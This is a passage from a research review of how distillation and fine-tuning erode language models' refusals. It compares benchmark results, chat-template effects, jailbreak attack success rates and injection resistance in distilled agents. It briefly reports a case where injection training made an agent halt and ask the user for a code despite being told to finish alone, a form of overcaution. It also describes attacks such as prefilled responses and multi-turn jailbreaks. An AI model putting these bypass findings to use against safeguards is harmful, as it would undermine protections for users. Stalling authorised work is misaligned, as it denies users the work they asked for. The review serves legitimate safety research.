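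Most distillation data is harmless, unlike those examples, but the same mechanism could still operate. Answers to ordinary questions almost never start with an apology, so training on thousands of them may make the model less likely to open with a refusal on any prompt. The loss would not reveal this because, as the toy calculation shows, a divergence confined to the first token of a long answer barely changes the average.

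This explanation is easy to test on a distilled student. If only the opening of the student's responses has changed, starting its response with "I cannot" should restore the refusal. Keeping the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their old values during training should also prevent the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues found that such a constraint reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

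Some refusal training is less shallow than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version raised the paper's measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text, taken from the 20th to the 100th token, from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained in stages also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the start of the answer.

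*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models that had the same safety post-training. One had also seen safety-related rewrites of web text throughout pre-training. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the other model's average attack success rate (ASR) by 11.58 points, while the model trained on the rewrites kept most of its refusals. This suggests that how a model acquired its refusals affects how easily it loses them. However, the model that kept most of its refusals was also much less capable in general.

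### The prompt template

Before a chat model reads a request, software wraps it in a template whose special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's answer should start. Developers use the template in refusal training and again in deployment. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse of what one might expect from this, namely that distillation in a different format would harm refusal because of the mismatch.

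They distilled three pairs of instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Half of the loss came from Dolly's answers and half from the forward KL to the teacher. They trained each student once with its normal chat template and once with plain text without special markers. In both cases they used LoRA, which updates only small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters.

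The students then received four sets of harmful requests in the normal chat template. The table's safety columns give the percentage of these requests that each student complied with. The utility score measures how much a student's answers to ordinary instructions overlap with reference answers.

| Student | Distillation | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
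| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 2.98 | 7.25 | 26.72 | 12.18 | 19.84 |
| | plain text | 3.07 | 6.00 | 27.36 | 29.81 | 24.75 |
| | chat template | 4.99 | 8.75 | 30.86 | 39.75 | 29.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.00 | 1.50 | 16.04 | 11.56 | 22.35 |
| | plain text | 0.00 | 1.50 | 19.18 | 14.25 | 23.63 |
| | chat template | 4.00 | 6.50 | 51.36 | 19.56 | 30.18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 0.00 | 2.75 | 36.29 | 17.69 | 22.46 |
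| | plain text | 1.06 | 3.25 | 34.93 | 17.81 | 23.96 |
| | chat template | 5.87 | 11.00 | 40.99 | 30.81 | 28.95 |

Distillation in the chat template made every student less safe on every benchmark, and always by more than distillation in plain text. The largest change was Gemma's on SORRY-Bench, from 16.04% to 51.36%. With plain text, most results stayed within about three points of the starting checkpoint. The exception is Llama's 29.81% on HarmBench, which looks like an outlier because three related runs with plain text on the student's side scored between 11.44% and 12.56%.

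The safer students also gained less utility. Budathoki and colleagues found that mixing the two formats did not remove this trade-off. With half the examples in the chat template, Gemma gained almost all the available utility (29.60), and its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 38.94%, about two-thirds of the full increase. The effect of the template persisted when they used reverse KL. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was then 18.86% after distillation in plain text and 41.29% after distillation in the chat template.

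Budathoki and colleagues also gave teacher and student different templates. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the rate was 16.90% when only the teacher used the chat template, 18.33% when only the student did and 51.36% when both did. Llama showed the same pattern. They conclude that the student's template is the main driver, but the combination is better supported as the cause, because Gemma did slightly better when only the student used the chat template than when both used plain text (19.18%).

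That result is hard to explain by any of the proposed causes. Fine-tuning on Dolly in the chat template without a teacher raised Gemma's rate to 53.18%, so a teacher reading plain text seems to have prevented most of the damage.

Distillation changed the models' internal states as well as their output. For each model, the team computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. They then compared the directions before and after distillation using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-text distillation, but after distillation in the chat template it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Gemma's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts also ended up less than half as far apart along this direction. However, the size of the shift did not predict how much safety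 behaviour a model lost, since Llama had the smallest shift and the largest increase on HarmBench.

A small experiment tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Adding the original direction back into the plain-text students lowered compliance with 40 harmful prompts in all three families, for example from 12.5% to zero in Qwen. Removing the direction from the chat-template students raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. Compliance fell in Llama, but the edit had made many of its answers incoherent.

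Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse partly in response to the chat template's markers, and that training on thousands of harmless examples with the same markers overwrites this association. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some independent support, finding that a model's internal signal of harmfulness is far clearer at the markers that open the assistant's turn than in the text the model then writes.

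On this account, the template used in distillation determines where overwriting does the most damage, so plain-text distillation should weaken refusal in plain text. When harmful requests had no chat markers, the plain-text students' compliance rates on SORRY-Bench were 12.7 to 21.1 percentage points higher than those of their starting checkpoints. For Qwen, the plain-text student became less safe than the chat-template one (57.65% compliance against 54.09%). The apparent protection from plain-text distillation therefore depends on every request using the chat template.

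### Too little capacity

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a student may lack the capacity to fit its teacher's distribution. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that forward and reverse KL lead to the same solution only if the student has enough capacity. If it doesn't, it can't reproduce all of the teacher's behaviour, and failing to reproduce rarely used behaviour such as refusal adds least to the loss.

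The students in these experiments could refuse before distillation, which is the main objection to blaming their small size for the loss of safety behaviour. Gemma 2 2B initially complied with none of the AdvBench requests, and training removed some of its refusals without changing its size.

Larger models can also lose safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-2-13B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, whose unsafe rates rose by 8.4, 6.8 and 0.9 points. They suspect that model family explains the differences better than size, since the Gemma models did badly at both sizes. Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Dolly in the chat template, and its SORRY-Bench rate rose by 34.3 points, close to the 37.1-point rise for the 2-billion-parameter version.

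Capacity may still limit how well a student learns fine distinctions, like those in o1-mini's boundary answers. That would explain why Gemma-2-2B, the smallest student in that experiment, was the only one that still lost safety after training on simple refusals, although the cause could also be its model family. Researchers could test this by distilling the same data into several sizes of one family and checking whether the loss of safety shrinks steadily as the student grows, and whether more refusal data makes the smallest student as safe as the larger ones.

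### Which causes belong to distillation

Overwriting, shallow refusal and the template effect are risks of any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on human-written answers. Each appeared in experiments with no teacher. They affect distillation because it is often a long and intensive round of fine-tuning.

Three problems can weaken safety behaviour in a distilled model, but only one of them, inheriting the teacher model's flaws, requires a teacher. Any training dataset can lack examples of refusals, though this matters more when distillation replaces the post-training in which a developer would normally teach the model to refuse. Small models have limited capacity however they are made, but distillation also requires the student to match a larger model.

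To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers need to compare it with ordinary fine-tuning of the same student on the same prompts. Budathoki and colleagues made this comparison in the chat template. Across SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, the distilled student was less safe in three of the six comparisons and safer in the other three. Most of the differences were small. The one large gap was on HarmBench, where the Llama student complied with 39.75% of requests after distillation and 22.50% after ordinary fine-tuning. Distilling with reverse KL instead of forward KL lowered the first figure to 26.63%, so the gap depended heavily on the choice of objective.

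## Refusal measured after distillation and across model sizes

In 2025 DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. R1's training included a reinforcement-learning stage that rewarded harmless answers. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on the distilled models, so anything they learned from R1 about refusing had to come from the examples.

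### The R1 students in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six student models. One part of their benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about identifying risky content. The other uses risky questions to measure how often the model refuses, how often it responds responsibly and how often its answer is harmful. The team ran the same tests on the models it took to be the students' starting checkpoints.

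| Student | Refused, before (%) | Refused, after (%) | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 58.96 | 58.96 | 15.77 | 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.15 | 60.48 | 7.13 | 3.02 |
| Llama 8B | 60.69 | 59.40 | 3.67 | 3.02 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.93 | 59.40 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.71 | 62.85 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 52.48 | 55.08 | 6.91 | 3.46 |

On average, refusals fell by only 1.29 percentage points, from 60.65% to 59.36%. Harmful answers also fell, from 5.58% to 3.13%. They became rarer in all three small students and the 70B student, but the 14B and 32B students began to give a few.

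Zhang, Lei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe, because the other measures got worse. The share of responsible answers fell by 4.93 points on average, and by 13.17 points in the 7B and 14B students. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 2.17 points. Discrimination was the weakest area. All six students refused fewer questions about it than their starting checkpoints, and the 7B student's accuracy at identifying discrimination fell from 61.52% to 36.09%.

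A lower refusal rate on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Refusals and harmful answers can both decrease because many answers are neither. Before distillation, the 14B model refused only 28.93% of the questions about discrimination, yet none of its answers to them was harmful.

Some of the improvement in the small student models may come from a better grasp of Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues point out that the 1.5B and 7B students started from models specialised in mathematics, and that Llama 8B had seen little Chinese. The distillation data contained many Chinese instructions, which could have helped all three understand the questions. The results might differ in English, which the models already understood better.

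The paper reports average scores for the six students and for all seven models including their teacher, R1, so R1's own scores can be calculated from these. R1 refused about 67.6% of the risky questions, and about 0.7% of its answers were harmful. The students' refusal rate was about 8 points lower, a much larger gap than the 1.29 points they had lost during distillation. On the multiple-choice questions, however, R1 scored about 71.4%, below the students' average of 74.0%.

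The China Unicom team then tried to repair the damage. It fine-tuned all seven models on about 50,000 examples, which combined safety instructions with worked reasoning problems so that the models would not lose their reasoning ability. The six students improved on every safety measure:

| Average of the six students | Starting checkpoints (%) | After distillation (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
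| Correct identification of risk | 76.17 | 74.00 | 83.12 |
| Refusals | 60.65 | 59.36 | 66.92 |
| Responsible answers | 55.58 | 50.65 | 65.88 |
| Harmful answers | 5.58 | 3.13 | 1.55 |

Reasoning scores fell slightly across the seven models, by at most 3.1% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and by 0.3% to 4.1% on a programming benchmark. The paper's text overstates the refusal gain for all seven models, giving it as 18.39%, when its table shows a rise of 8.39 points, from 60.54% to 68.93%.

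The repair shows that these models were still capable of refusing after distillation. The team asked its questions directly, so the results do not show whether the repaired models would withstand a jailbreak. The team also did not test whether the models had started to refuse harmless questions, a common side effect of training on refusals.

### The R1 students under attack

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of prompts, two of which together included 56 jailbreak techniques. They also added misleading text at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's response.

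On the AdvBench requests, with misleading text at the end of the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student had an attack success rate (ASR) of 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for the model that Li and colleagues name as its parent. Most models resisted this attack fairly well, and it raised the average ASR across all 32 models by only 2.8 to 5.0 points. In the Chinese tests, the Llama student had refused more often than its starting checkpoint and given half as many harmful answers, so good results on direct questions did not guarantee good results under attack.

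The size of the increase is uncertain because the two teams disagree about which model the student was trained from. Li and colleagues name Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues name the later Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If it was the later model, the 7.9% comes from an earlier release than the student's starting point, and the increase of 50.7 points includes the effect of whatever Meta changed between the two releases. The student's 58.6% is a poor result either way.

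They also disagree about the 14B and 32B Qwen students. The Huawei team says that DeepSeek started from base models, which have had no training as assistants, but the China Unicom team compares the students with the assistant-trained Instruct versions. If the Huawei team is right, these two students had no refusal training to lose, and their lower scores in Chinese would mean only that Alibaba's post-training produced safer models than DeepSeek's distillation did.

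Li and colleagues report that distillation made the 32B Qwen student more resistant to misleading text at the end of the prompt. It did the same for a newer 8B student, which DeepSeek made by distilling an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B. Under the stronger version of this attack on SORRY-Bench, 9.04% of the 8B student's responses were unsafe, compared with 16.07% for Qwen3-8B. When the misleading text came at the start of the response, the student did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B, with 37.25% of its responses unsafe compared with 36.49%.

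Distillation made several student models more vulnerable, particularly when an attacker could write the start of the response, but its effect varied with the student and the attack. These results support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that simple distillation of reasoning causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment".

### Unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers

The Huawei team's scoring method also puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. An R1 student writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either part is unsafe. A reasoning model can therefore fail because of what it writes about a harmful request before refusing it, while an ordinary chat model that refuses immediately cannot fail this way.

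Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning. On SORRY-Bench, with no attack added, 8.79% of its responses were unsafe when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, 15.63% were unsafe if the reasoning was counted, and 11.48% if only the final answer was. More than half of the apparent difference between the two modes therefore came from responses in which only the reasoning was unsafe.

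The judge, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, also tended to flag harmless reasoning. In one example, a model refused to explain how to spread fake news, and the judge labelled its reasoning safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%. Li and colleagues ran the judge nine times on each response and took the majority verdict, which removes most random errors but not a consistent bias.

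This matters for the result on the 70B Llama student because its supposed parent writes no separate reasoning. Some of the student's 58.6% may be refusals that followed reasoning the judge considered unsafe. The team's table of separate scores for reasoning and answers omits this student, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Distilled models outside the R1 family

Several other models in the Huawei tests also came from distillation, although Li and colleagues do not discuss them as students. One is Qwen3-8B, whose teacher may have been Qwen3-32B. The SORRY-Bench results allow a comparison between the two:

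| Condition | Qwen3-8B, unsafe (%) | Qwen3-32B, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added attack, direct answer | 8.79 | 7.03 |
| No added attack, with reasoning | 15.63 | 21.88 |
| Misleading text at the end of the prompt, with reasoning | 16.07 | 22.54 |
| Misleading text at the start of the response, with reasoning | 36.49 | 39.14 |

The 8B model was safer than the 32B model in every condition with reasoning, and slightly less safe when both answered directly. Both models can write reasoning, so counting that reasoning in the comparison does not favour either in advance. If Qwen3-32B was the teacher, distillation into a model a quarter of the size produced no consistent loss of safety in this case.

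Google distilled every Gemma 3 model, and Li and colleagues rank Gemma 3 among the three safest of the 13 families they tested. Mistral AI's Ministral 3 14B, also distilled, is slightly too large to count as a small model here, but its Instruct version had a lower attack success rate than several much larger models, including the flagship Qwen3 model. This outside evidence is useful because Mistral's technical report contains no safety evaluation.

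Ministral 3 also shows how much training after pre-training affects safety. The Instruct version was consistently safer than the Reasoning version. Both have 14 billion parameters and come from the same family, so neither size nor distillation in pre-training can explain the difference.

The R1 students stand out because DeepSeek stopped after fine-tuning them on R1's text, whereas Google added safety training and the Qwen team added on-policy distillation. These differences suggest that the harm depends on the distillation method and the training that follows it, but they can't prove it because the models also differ in their data and developers.

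### A safer teacher, in ten languages

The R1 students learned mainly to reason. In the multilingual experiment described earlier, Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead tried to teach students to refuse, by fine-tuning them on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to harmful prompts. Gemma-2-2B became much less safe and Qwen3-8B slightly less safe, while the change in Llama-3-8B was not significant.

Distillation widened the gap in unsafe rate between each of the three students and their teacher, o1-mini, but by different amounts. The teacher's unsafe rate was 3.1%. Gemma's was 1.9 points higher than that before distillation and 18.5 points higher afterwards, so distillation accounts for nearly all of its final gap. Qwen's gap doubled from 2.6 to 5.2 points. Llama's grew only from 9.4 to 10.8 points, so a comparison of just the finished student and the teacher might lead someone to blame distillation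 for a weakness that was mostly there already.

The damage also varied by language. Gemma got worse by 14.0 points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and by 18.1 points in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have much less training text. Qwen got worse by 1.7 and 6.1 points in the same two groups.

Qwen's increase came partly from greater fluency. Before distillation, the model seemed safer in Swahili partly because 87% of its answers were invalid, meaning irrelevant or not in natural sentences. The distillation data contained no Swahili, but the share of invalid answers still fell by about 10%, and the share of unsafe answers rose correspondingly.

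The opposite happened with Llama in Javanese, another language absent from the distillation data. Its share of invalid answers halved, but the answers that replaced them were mostly safe, and its unsafe rate fell by about 3%. Better command of a language can therefore make a student either safer or less safe, depending on whether the answers that replace its invalid ones are safe.

The team checked its judge, GPT-4o, on 300 answers from the fine-tuned students. GPT-4o labelled 150 of them unsafe, and human reviewers labelled 136 unsafe. This difference is too small to explain Gemma's result, and a judge that is equally strict before and after distillation won't create an increase anyway. Gemma's unsafe rate still reached 19.8% when the team updated all of its parameters instead of training only small add-on matrices, so the add-on matrices did not cause the increase either.

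### A student as large as its teacher

Distillation usually makes a model smaller, so it is hard to tell whether a student is less safe because of its training or its size. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) distilled the medical model Meditron-7B into LLaMA-3 8B. The student has about 1 billion more parameters than the teacher, so a lack of parameters can't explain any loss of safety.

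Jahan and Sun collected answers to ordinary medical questions from the teacher model, Meditron, and fine-tuned the student on 25,000 of them, none of which were refusals. They then gave the teacher, the student and the untuned LLaMA-3 8B the same 50 harmful medical requests, and used the safety classifier LLaMA Guard to judge the answers. They repeated the test with 5,000 requests that another model had generated.

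| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Meditron-7B) | 33 (66%) | 48.88 |
| Starting checkpoint (LLaMA-3 8B) | 23 (46%) | 47.66 |
| Student | 43 (86%) | 65.28 |

The student was less safe than both its teacher and its starting checkpoint in both tests. The larger test gives a firmer estimate of the difference, because the smaller one has only 50 handwritten requests, each worth two percentage points. In the larger test, the student's unsafe rate was 16.4 points higher than its teacher's and 17.6 points higher than its starting checkpoint's.

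Another of their measurements casts doubt on the scores for the handwritten requests. According to Jahan and Sun, Meditron refused 86% of them, yet the judge called 66% of its answers unsafe. Both figures can be right only if the judge labelled many refusals unsafe, or if the team counted as refusals many answers that still contained harmful information. Either way, the student seems to have refused far less often than its teacher, since it refused only 6% of the requests.

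It is also doubtful that the student learned much from this particular teacher. Jahan and Sun describe the student as a close imitation, but its answers to ordinary medical questions were more similar to the untuned LLaMA-3's (a similarity score of 0.54) than to Meditron's (0.42). On the same measure, the untuned model was closer to Meditron (0.50) than the student was. On a second measure, the student was slightly closer to the teacher, by 0.35 to 0.32.

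The student may have learned to answer any medical question it received, so fine-tuning on medical questions and answers from any source might have had the same effect. The amount of training seems to have mattered, since a student trained on 5,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 76% of the handwritten requests and one trained on 10,000 did so for 86%.

Jahan and Sun call the untuned LLaMA-3 a "base model". If they mean the version without assistant training, it had few refusals to lose, and its unsafe rate may have been lower partly because its answers were too unhelpful to do harm. The experiment still shows that a student can become less safe than its teacher without being smaller, but not how much of the change came from losing safety training.

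### Refusal across model sizes

The broadest survey of small models is *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, in which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model received 70 harmful questions, both directly and through 11 jailbreak methods. The average attack success rate (ASR) was above 40% for 61% of the models. When asked directly, 37.3% of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the questions.

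Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison. One was StableLM-2-12B-Chat, whose family includes two models with 1.6 billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each for direct questions and several of the jailbreaks.

| Method | StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat (%) | StableLM-2-Zephyr-1.6B (%) | StableLM-2-12B-Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.7 | 61.4 | 18.6 |
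| Crescendo | 45.7 | 54.3 | 40.0 |
| PAIR | 84.3 | 78.6 | 75.7 |
| AutoDAN | 65.7 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0 | 67.1 | 94.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 51.4 |

The two small models were three to four times as likely as the 12B model to answer a direct harmful question. But under the AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive jailbreak attacks, the 12B model was the most vulnerable of the three. A buyer who tested only direct questions would greatly overestimate how much safer the 12B model is.

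The effect is weaker in the Qwen3 family. The attack success rate (ASR) for direct questions fell from 35.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 22.9% at 4 billion and 20.0% at 14 billion. Averaged over all 12 methods, the ASR was 40.5% at 4 billion and 40.6% at 14 billion.

Across the 59 small models, Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between size and average ASR. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.11 and not statistically significant. For AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable to these two attacks. In one model family, the ASR under AutoDAN rose from 34.3% at 360 million parameters to 61.4% at 1.7 billion.

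Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater ability, since a model has to understand an elaborate jailbreak before the jailbreak can work. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fit this explanation. Models with higher scores were much less likely to answer direct harmful questions (a correlation of −0.71), but more likely to comply under Crescendo (0.54), a jailbreak that spreads its request over several turns of conversation. The two MobiLlama models answered 52.9% and 64.3% of the direct questions harmfully, but only 1.4% and 8.6% under Crescendo. Their replies to the jailbreaks were often irrelevant, so the low figures reflect a failure to understand the prompts more than a refusal to answer them.

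Weak models also do less harm when they comply. Most of the less robust families produced very repetitive text when attacks succeeded. One TinyLlama model, for example, repeated a general phrase instead of giving details. The judge counts such an answer as a successful attack, just as it counts detailed instructions.

Li and colleagues likewise found no consistent relation between size and safety in their 32 models, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable. Gemma was the exception, though that trend is based on only two models. Their ranking uses each model's highest ASR across several versions of the misleading text, so it gives little weight to the direct questions on which larger models tend to do better. Their sample also has no models under 3 billion parameters, which excludes most of those in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

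The two studies suggest that greater size helps a model refuse plain harmful requests but gives little protection against a skilled attacker. Even the effect on plain requests is uncertain, because no developer in either study trained several sizes on identical safety data. Training choices at a fixed size can matter as much. The ASR of a fine-tuned MiniCPM-2B model for direct questions rose from 18.6% to 45.7% after its developers added preference training.

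### Why the R1 students rank differently

The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student gave the most harmful answers of the six in the Chinese tests. In Wang and colleagues' survey, however, its average ASR was 28.9%, and only three of the 59 models had a lower average. Li and colleagues did not test it, but they rank the R1 students as a group among the three most vulnerable families. These findings can all be correct because the studies measured different things.

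The studies tested models and combined results differently. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used direct questions, Wang and colleagues averaged results across 12 attack methods, and Li and colleagues took the worst result from several. Suppose one model has an ASR of 5%, 5% and 80% under three attacks, and another has 35% under each. The first has a lower average (30% against 35%) but a much higher maximum (80% against 35%). A student with one serious weakness, such as at the start of its response, will therefore do much worse in the Huawei ranking than in the survey.

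The comparison models also differ. Many of the survey's models come from small projects and answer most direct harmful questions, so a moderately safe student ranks high. The Huawei team compared the R1 students with recent models from large companies, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, the safest family in the team's tests.

The judges also evaluated different text. The Huawei team's judge examined both the reasoning and the answer. Wang and colleagues used another classifier and stopped each response after 512 tokens. R1 students often reason at length, so this limit may have cut off some responses before the answer began. That would make a student look safer than it is, but a classifier could also mistake unfinished reasoning for a harmful answer, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

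The survey also shows that a student can rank well and still be less safe than it was before distillation. Wang and colleagues report that the 1.5B and 7B students were substantially more vulnerable than their starting checkpoints, especially to direct questions, where their attack success rates were 27.1% and 51.4% respectively. The students nearly always began their reasoning by working out how to do what the user had asked, with no sign of recognising that the request was harmful.

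Wang and colleagues suspect that the distillation data lacked examples of reasoning about safety. They tested two other 1.5B students, whose developers had included such examples, and found average attack success rates of 6.7% and 1.6%. A student that refused almost every request would also have a low attack success rate, so these results don't show that the models had learned to recognise harm.

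### Which safety gap each study measures

The table shows which of the three comparisons each study allows.

| Study | Teacher | Starting checkpoint | Same size, trained otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues (R1 students in Chinese) | Yes, by subtraction from the averages | Yes, but the 14B and 32B checkpoints are in dispute | Only if those checkpoints are wrong |
| Li and colleagues (32 models) | Possibly, for Qwen3-8B | Yes, but the 70B checkpoint is in dispute | Yes, across developers |
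| Zhang, Liu and colleagues (ten languages) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jahan and Sun (medical) | Yes, at nearly equal size | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues (59 small models) | No | Yes, for two R1 students | Yes, across developers |

The strongest evidence that a model refused less after distillation than its starting checkpoint did is for Gemma-2-2B in the multilingual experiment, because the checkpoint is known, the change is large and repeated runs confirmed it. For the R1 students, whether refusal fell depends on the language, the attack and which model DeepSeek started from. None of the five studies fine-tuned the same checkpoint on the same prompts with answers from another source, so even the clearest losses could come from fine-tuning in general rather than distillation.

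The comparison with the teacher matters more to a developer choosing a backbone model, and its results are also mixed. All three students of o1-mini were less safe than their teacher, while Qwen3-8B did better in most conditions than the larger model that may have taught it.

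## Distilling agents from recorded actions

A developer can distill a chat model using only questions and the teacher's answers. In agent distillation, the teacher carries out tasks with tools, and the student trains on recordings of that work, called trajectories. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) divides each step of a trajectory into the teacher's written reasoning $t_i$, its action $c_i$ and the result $o_i$. For the email assistant, a step could consist of a note that it needs the latest messages, a call to the mail tool and the ten messages the tool returns.

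A common training objective is

$$L_{\text{agent}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p_S(t_i, c_i \mid q, h_i)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the user's task, $H$ is the number of steps and $h_i$ is everything that happened before step $i$. This is response-based distillation, except that $h_i$ includes tool results, which neither the user nor the teacher wrote. The student doesn't learn to write those results, but it does learn what to do after reading them. Some methods refine the objective. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents* (2025), for example, computes separate losses for the reasoning and the actions.

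The method produces capable small agents. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) found that these agents could match or beat models one size larger that had learned only from a teacher's written reasoning, especially on tasks outside the training domain.

### What clean trajectories teach

A trajectory is clean if none of its tool results contains a planted instruction. Tool results in a clean trajectory can still contain guidance that the teacher is right to follow. For example, an error message may include an instruction to log in first, or an email may contain a code that the agent has to enter. The recorded solution includes following this guidance, so training makes the student more likely to follow such guidance.

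Clean trajectories never show the teacher ignoring an instruction in a tool result. A student could therefore reach the same training loss whether it follows every instruction it finds there or only legitimate guidance. Developers also tend to discard failed trajectories. *Student-Centered Distillation* keeps only trajectories with correct final answers, so the training data contains few cases in which acting on a tool result went badly.

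This argument shows that clean trajectories don't teach resistance to injections, but not that they reduce whatever resistance the student already had. Most tool results contain data, such as prices or dates, and using data is different from obeying a command. Clean trajectories also show the teacher pursuing the user's task to the end, which might make a student harder to divert.

Training models to resist injections, which is the opposite kind of training, offers some indirect support. *RAISED* (2026) describes a model that, before this training, retrieved a verification code through its tools and completed a password change the user had authorised. Afterwards, it stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish the task alone. The paper attributes the change to training that consistently discouraged following directions in tool results and gave little encouragement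 to act on legitimate ones. If one-sided training can make a model too reluctant to act on tool results, the reverse could plausibly make it too willing.

*CoDeL* (2026), a defence against injections, uses clean trajectories to teach a model to follow the user's task and use harmless tool results. It adds trajectories in which an attack failed and corrected versions of those in which one succeeded. Its designers evidently did not expect clean trajectories to teach resistance.

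### The missing before-and-after measurement

To test the claim that distilled agents are easier to hijack, researchers would measure a small model's attack success rate (ASR) under injection, train the model on clean trajectories from a larger one, and measure the ASR again on the same tasks. They would also need to report utility, because a more capable agent can carry out more of the attacks it falls for. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

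*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates on AgentDojo before and after training small models on recorded trajectories. The rate fell from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B. The team planted instructions in about half of the tool results in these trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write reasoning that identified them and explained why the correct action was better. Agent distillation can evidently make a small model more resistant to injected instructions when the recordings include attacks.

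The two comparison students in the team's ablation experiment also trained on attacked trajectories. The team made these by adding attacks to clean recordings, so it could have obtained the missing figure by training another student on the original recordings.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune agents on successful clean trajectories, then train them with reinforcement learning in environments that contain attacks. They report that their training data improves security on AgentDojo, but an improvement after both stages does not isolate the effect of the clean trajectories.

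Two other results suggest that fine-tuning can increase resistance to injection, though neither comes from training on clean multi-step trajectories. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data centred on obeying the developer's standing instructions. Its ASR on the easiest AgentDojo tasks fell from 4.24% to 0.91%. In *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025), small models fine-tuned to write function calls lost 1–2% of their performance under injection, compared with 10–15% when they were given a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The paper measured whether the models still wrote the right call, not whether the attacks succeeded.

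Some early research on injections left out small models. The benchmark *InjecAgent* (2024) excluded small open models fine-tuned for tool use because there were few of them and they generally performed poorly. That reason is now out of date, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completes about 61% of AgentDojo's tasks when there is no attack.

### Refusals lost through harmless agent tasks

The evidence about refusal is better. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on recordings of harmless agent tasks. Three open models learned web navigation and, separately, code generation, while two closed small-tier models learned only code generation. The team then gave each model harmful tasks as user requests and counted how many it completed and how many it refused.

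| Model | Harmful web tasks completed (%) | Harmful web tasks refused (%) | Harmful code tasks completed (%) | Harmful code tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.81 → 61.90 | 31.75 → 7.94 | 43.38 → 66.06 | 15.17 → 2.60 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 26.98 → 53.97 | 3.17 → 4.76 | 63.29 → 72.39 | 13.70 → 1.48 |
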